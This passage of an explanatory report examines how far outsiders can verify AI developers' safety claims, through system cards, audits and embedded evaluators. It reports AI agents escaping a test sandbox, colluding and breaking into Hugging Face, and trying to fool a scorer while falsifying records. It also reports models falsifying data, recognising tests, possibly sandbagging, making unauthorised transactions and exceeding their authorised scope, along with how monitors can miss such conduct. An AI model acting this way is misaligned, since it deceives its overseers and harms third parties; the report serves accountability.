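| Astra is the world's most aligned model | No, because there is no agreed measure | No |
| Astra never went after the forbidden target in the hacking test | Yes | Not without OpenAI's planted targets and a version of Astra with its cyber safeguards off |
| Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Only if OpenAI opens its records |
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians | Yes | Yes, because the test is public and developers can pay to use the model |
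| The version on general release refuses to write working demonstrations of security flaws | Yes | Yes, by asking it to |

The last two rows show why precision is useful. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the HealthBench score as 63.4, but the company corrected it in the system card after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI also reports that Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations, so "refuses" is slightly too strong.

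The claims outsiders can check most easily provide little evidence of whether Astra will respect a user's limits. The zero on the hacking test is more direct evidence, but readers have to trust OpenAI's report of it, and a careless company could publish the same figure.

OpenAI has reasons not to publish everything. Attackers could use details of its safeguards, and a model may learn the answers to published test questions in training. But it could still let an outside laboratory repeat the tests in confidence and publish the results. When it replaces a test, it could also release the old tasks with the model's full responses.

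### Published rules of conduct

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, which gives users a standard to cite in complaints. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users who disliked the model's tone could therefore also say that it had broken OpenAI's own rule. But the rule didn't stop the release, because OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy before launch.

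A tester can check whether a model follows a rule against flattery by asking it the same question from both sides of a quarrel. It is much harder to show that a model has broken a rule to use good judgement. Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on judgement, which may help Claude in situations nobody foresaw but gives outsiders fewer clear breaches to point to.

Companies test whether their models follow these rules. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 "adheres well to its constitution". It found that Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was also much less sycophantic, though slightly more likely to discourage or moralise. Anthropic wrote the rules, trained the models and judged the results, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

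### When a model recognises a test

A model might behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, another outside group, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo believes that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

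The odds rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose an untrustworthy model recognises a share *t* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, and passes each of the others with probability *q*. Its overall pass rate is then

P(pass if untrustworthy) = t + (1 − t)q

Suppose, with invented figures, that *q* is 20% and a trustworthy model passes 99% of the time. If the untrustworthy model never recognises a test, one pass raises a user's confidence from 50% to about 83%. If it recognises half the tests, one pass raises her confidence only to about 62%.

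OpenAI tried to address this in its simulation of staff tasks. When it left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check is reasonable, but it removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always express its awareness of being tested. Researchers can also suppress this awareness inside a model. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when they did.

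Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they weren't real, the attacks would be weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

A model could also hide what it can do by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission in the system card that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is already doing so on safety tasks it doesn't like. His worry doesn't prove that Astra is sandbagging. But OpenAI's admission is more informative than its praise for Astra,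 because a company interested only in sales would be less likely to publish it.

### Withdrawn promises and costly decisions

Some safety documents contain promises about what a company will do. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic also changed the policy openly. Still, anyone who had trusted the company because of the pledge lost that reason and had no say in the change. A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of what the company will do at that point.

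Evidence is stronger when the developer gives something up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. The company had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing. Such delays are expensive for a company competing with Anthropic and Google.

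Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In April 2025, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Bad test results seem to have stopped this launch, which is some evidence that OpenAI now takes such results more seriously.

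The decision has other possible explanations. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident could have brought lawsuits or stricter regulation, so even a company that cared little about its users would have had reason to wait. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons that the report didn't mention. Without the test results, outsiders can't judge how bad they were or whether OpenAI would release a model with slightly better ones.

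The decision gives users a little more reason to trust OpenAI's judgement about releases, but it doesn't show that the Astra already on sale is safe. If anything, it is a reason not to assume that the next version will be as well behaved, since OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model only weeks before.

### Whether users can use any of this

The documents are public, but few users could find what they need in them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to 232 pages, according to AllThings.How. Anthropic also offers "accessible highlights" on its Transparency Hub website, but the hub's entry on Opus 4.7's capabilities refers readers to section 8 of the card. OpenAI's safety summary for Astra has only seven points, but they include phrases such as "Pareto improvement" and "steganographic CoT reasoning".

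Some information reaches users while they work. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause a task if Astra seems to be going beyond the user's instructions. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to continue. This is much easier to use than a system card. But the monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before the task is paused. OpenAI also warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour, so a user who never sees a pause can't tell whether the agent behaved well or the monitor missed something.

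A developer could put the results that matter most to users on one page for each version of an assistant. The page would show how often the assistant wrongly reported success, exceeded its instructions or spent money without permission. It would also show who ran the tests and what had changed since the last version. Even imperfect figures could help users choose precautions. For example, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, with the usual confirmation rules in place. A user who read this might still let Astra compare flights, but give it a card with a low spending limit.

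## Outside investigations and audits

A developer's figures are more convincing if outsiders have checked them. One such check is an audit, in which an outside body examines a developer or its system against stated criteria. So far, few outsiders have worked inside AI companies. The best-documented case followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

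### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to its technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat, passed messages to one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

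| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents that are passing messages and probing its network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. |
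| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 20 July | After a new alert the day before, OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs. |

The link between the two companies is well supported. When they compared records on 20 July, credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Each company had made its record before it knew of the connection.

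Less evidence supports OpenAI's account of its own conduct. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and didn't mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. It disclosed them five weeks later in the technical report, where it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The admission is credible, but readers have only OpenAI's word that the list of missed signals is complete.

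OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving Australia's Medicare portal and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had acted faster in July, when it told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so silence would have been risky. A developer has more freedom over timing when nobody else has gone public. The delay may be innocent, for example if OpenAI needed time to work out what had happened, but users can't tell.

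### What the outside investigators added

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the breach at OpenAI's offices. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

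OpenAI had said in July that its models were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents' main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many aimed to alter the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications that agents had made as experiments. This matters for alignment because an agent that copies an answer is easier to supervise than a group that tries to deceive its examiners.

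The two August reports are not independent of each other. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation by METR and Redwood, who worked from data that OpenAI supplied. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to check it. They wrote one report together, so their findings count as a single source.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and pointed out that these were incomplete. OpenAI then provided many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outsiders can add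 this kind of check even when the company supplies the data, and a company that had held back many transcripts would probably have failed it.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved in the attack. Many transcripts were extremely long, so they couldn't read everything and had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. They say that the model made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that they can't rule out that it misled them.

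### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and the earlier incidents in training. Nobody outside OpenAI therefore had permission to answer the questions that bear most directly on whether it deserves trust.

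The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR had proposed a broader investigation. It would also examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which parts of their training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

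OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and the investigators could state whether the removals mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

In a footnote more revealing than the redaction terms, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be lenient, even if they take no money from it.

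A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't grant it.

### What makes an audit count as evidence

An audit needs criteria that define what passing means. The Hugging Face investigation was not an audit in this sense, because the investigators answered questions without giving a verdict. EY's report on Apple's servers came closer, because EY gave an opinion on whether stated controls had worked. An auditor also needs enough access to find faults, the competence to recognise them, and enough independence to report them. The results need to be public, and failure has to be possible, because users can't learn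 anything about a company from an audit that every company passes.

These requirements multiply. Let *f* be the chance that the auditor finds a serious failing if there is one, which depends on access and competence. Let *r* be the chance that the public hears about it, which depends on independence and the right to publish. If sound developers always get a clean report, a clean report multiplies the odds that a developer is sound by

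1 / (1 − fr)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user is 50% confident that an assistant has no serious problem. Let *f* be the chance that an audit finds a serious problem if there is one, and *r* the chance that a problem it finds is reported. If *f* is 80% and *r* is 90%, a clean report raises her confidence to about 78%. If the developer can suppress most bad news and *r* falls to 30%, the same report raises it to only 57%. If the auditor is honest but sees very little, so that *f* is 20% and *r* is 90%, her confidence rises to only 55%.

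The science of testing limits *f* no matter how much access an auditor has. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable with each step from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents together.

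### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control.

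Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that it sought such control in all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports. However, readers may need that information to judge the risk.

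On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms can be compared with those of earlier work at OpenAI, described in METR (2026), CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

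| Examination | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model, a version without guardrails, and its written reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face (July–August) | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | OpenAI could redact, and the investigators could say whether it mattered |
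| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring system (July–August) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI got 61 pages and the public got a summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research, covert misbehaviour (from November) | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two public reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
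| Transluce, quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (from November) | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and staff | Nothing public about internal-only models |

The review of the monitoring system found several flaws, so these arrangements can produce findings unfavorable to the developer. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so users have only OpenAI's word for them.

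Under Apollo's terms, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that a gap exists, which they couldn't learn from the public summary of the monitoring review.

The new terms still fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint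 about the company might well stay silent. thezvi says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves both the assessors and the staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come from the announcements. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These are first pilots, and terms this detailed are better than a vague promise. But a user who relied in September on the promise of "employee-like access" would have been wrong about what outsiders would see.

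### What the law can compel

A developer can refuse a volunteer auditor but not a regulator with legal powers. The laws and bills would strengthen different parts of an audit.

| Scheme | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers under the AI Act (since August 2026) | Compulsory access to documents and models, with fines | Whether users hear anything about a particular product |
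| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Models released between audits |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | Whether anyone has to commission an audit |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | State-approved private bodies that certify developers | Whether developers would pick the most lenient one |
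| Developers' pledges on embedded evaluators | Expert access to unreleased models and training | Nearly all the terms, which the developer negotiates |
| White House accord (September 2026) | A shared public commitment to outside auditors or evaluators | Criteria, access, publication and enforcement |

The European Commission has the strongest claim to access. It can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. The developer doesn't choose the examiner, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has these powers to enforce the law, not to advise consumers, so a user may learn of an evaluation only if it ends in a public penalty.

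An annual audit like Illinois's is better suited to checking a company's practices, such as whether it investigates alerts properly, than to assessing a particular model. OpenAI's leading model changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in a few months, so an audited model could be out of date before anyone reads the report.

California's AB 1405 concerns auditors, while SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection when people sued them for harm. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also to look for a lenient certifier. If certificates were too easy to get, injured users would lose part of their legal remedy and get little evidence in return.

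Six companies signed the White House accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and a careless company could sign it as easily as a careful one. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under it. But outsiders can't use the accord to force a company to keep cooperating.

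### Judging the auditor

A user who can't judge an assistant and relies on an auditor has to judge the auditor instead. If an accreditation body vouches for the auditor, she has to judge that body too, and so on without end, as a sceptic about expertise would expect.

Users who rely on an audit also need evidence that they can trust the auditor. This regress is less damaging than it looks, because questions about the auditor are easier to answer. Hardly anyone can tell whether an AI model is hiding its reasoning, but many more people can find out who paid the auditor, who could edit the report, and whether the auditor has ever published something that a company it audited disliked. Goldman includes similar questions in his list for novices who face rival experts. The answers leave users with some uncertainty, as they would have when choosing a surgeon.

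Institutions can also deter auditors and developers from misleading people, for example by holding them legally liable. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. These are allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would never show an invited investigator, but a company that expects to be sued has less reason to invite investigators in or to write down what it finds.

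Accreditation can remove incompetent auditors if the field agrees on what counts as competent work. Accountants have standards for examining a company's books. AI evaluators are still arguing about how to test even the simplest systems, so an accreditation body set up now might only certify that an auditor follows a procedure nobody has shown to work.

Rival auditors help most when the developer can't choose which results to publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound developer always passes and an unsound one passes any one audit 30% of the time. A single pass raises a user's confidence from 50% to about 77%. If the developer can commission three independent audits and publish only a favourable one, an unsound developer will have a pass to publish 66% of the time, and seeing that pass raises the user's confidence to only 60%. If all three auditors have to publish and all report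 a pass, her confidence rises to about 97%. The last figure holds only if the auditors' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if all three worked from the same transcripts chosen by the developer.

The most familiar objection is that auditors often depend on the companies they audit for their fees. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. A harsh report could put Accenture's much larger relationship with Anthropic at risk, though its staff may still do honest work. A related doubt applies to Goodfire. According to thezvi, The Information reported that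 OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and the main audience for its assessment is OpenAI's own researchers.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that the way auditors are paid changes what they report. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared two systems for auditing pollution from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Chimney emissions are also much easier to measure than alignment. But AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a body they didn't control could assign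 the auditors.

Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't solve the problem of access. METR takes no fee from OpenAI, but its staff worried that they wouldn't be invited back. Auditors are free of that worry only if developers have to let them in.

### A result for the version in use

Even a well-run audit may not show whether a user should trust the assistant on her phone for the task she has in mind. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in that test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That claim matters more to customers than the number of messages the agents exchanged, but it comes from OpenAI alone.

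METR's June test covered a named model that people could use, but METR reached it through a developer's connection, not the ChatGPT app, and measured its ability at software tasks. Outsiders can also run out of time before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, which was the most relevant version.

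*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But users may then read about a fault in a version they no longer have, and need a second test to know whether the new version is better.

Some organisations publish ratings for the public. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives developers letter grades for safety, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. It asks whether outsiders tested a model before release, and OpenAI named government institutes and independent laboratories in its answer. The grades are easy to read, but each covers a whole company, and a developer can get credit for outside testing regardless of what the testers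 found.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films and games for parents, offers something closer to a consumer label. It rates the risks of particular AI products for young people, and in 2025 it rated the child and teenage versions of Google's Gemini as high risk. Parents can find and understand these ratings without knowing anything about AI testing. The outside reviewers can see what the product does but not how Google trained it. Google can also replace the model without renaming the product, so a rating may describe an older model than the one in use.

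A label for an AI assistant could stay current if it named the exact version, expired when the developer changed that version, and came with attestation that the named version was running. No scheme described here combines independent results on users' everyday tasks with a check on the version in use.
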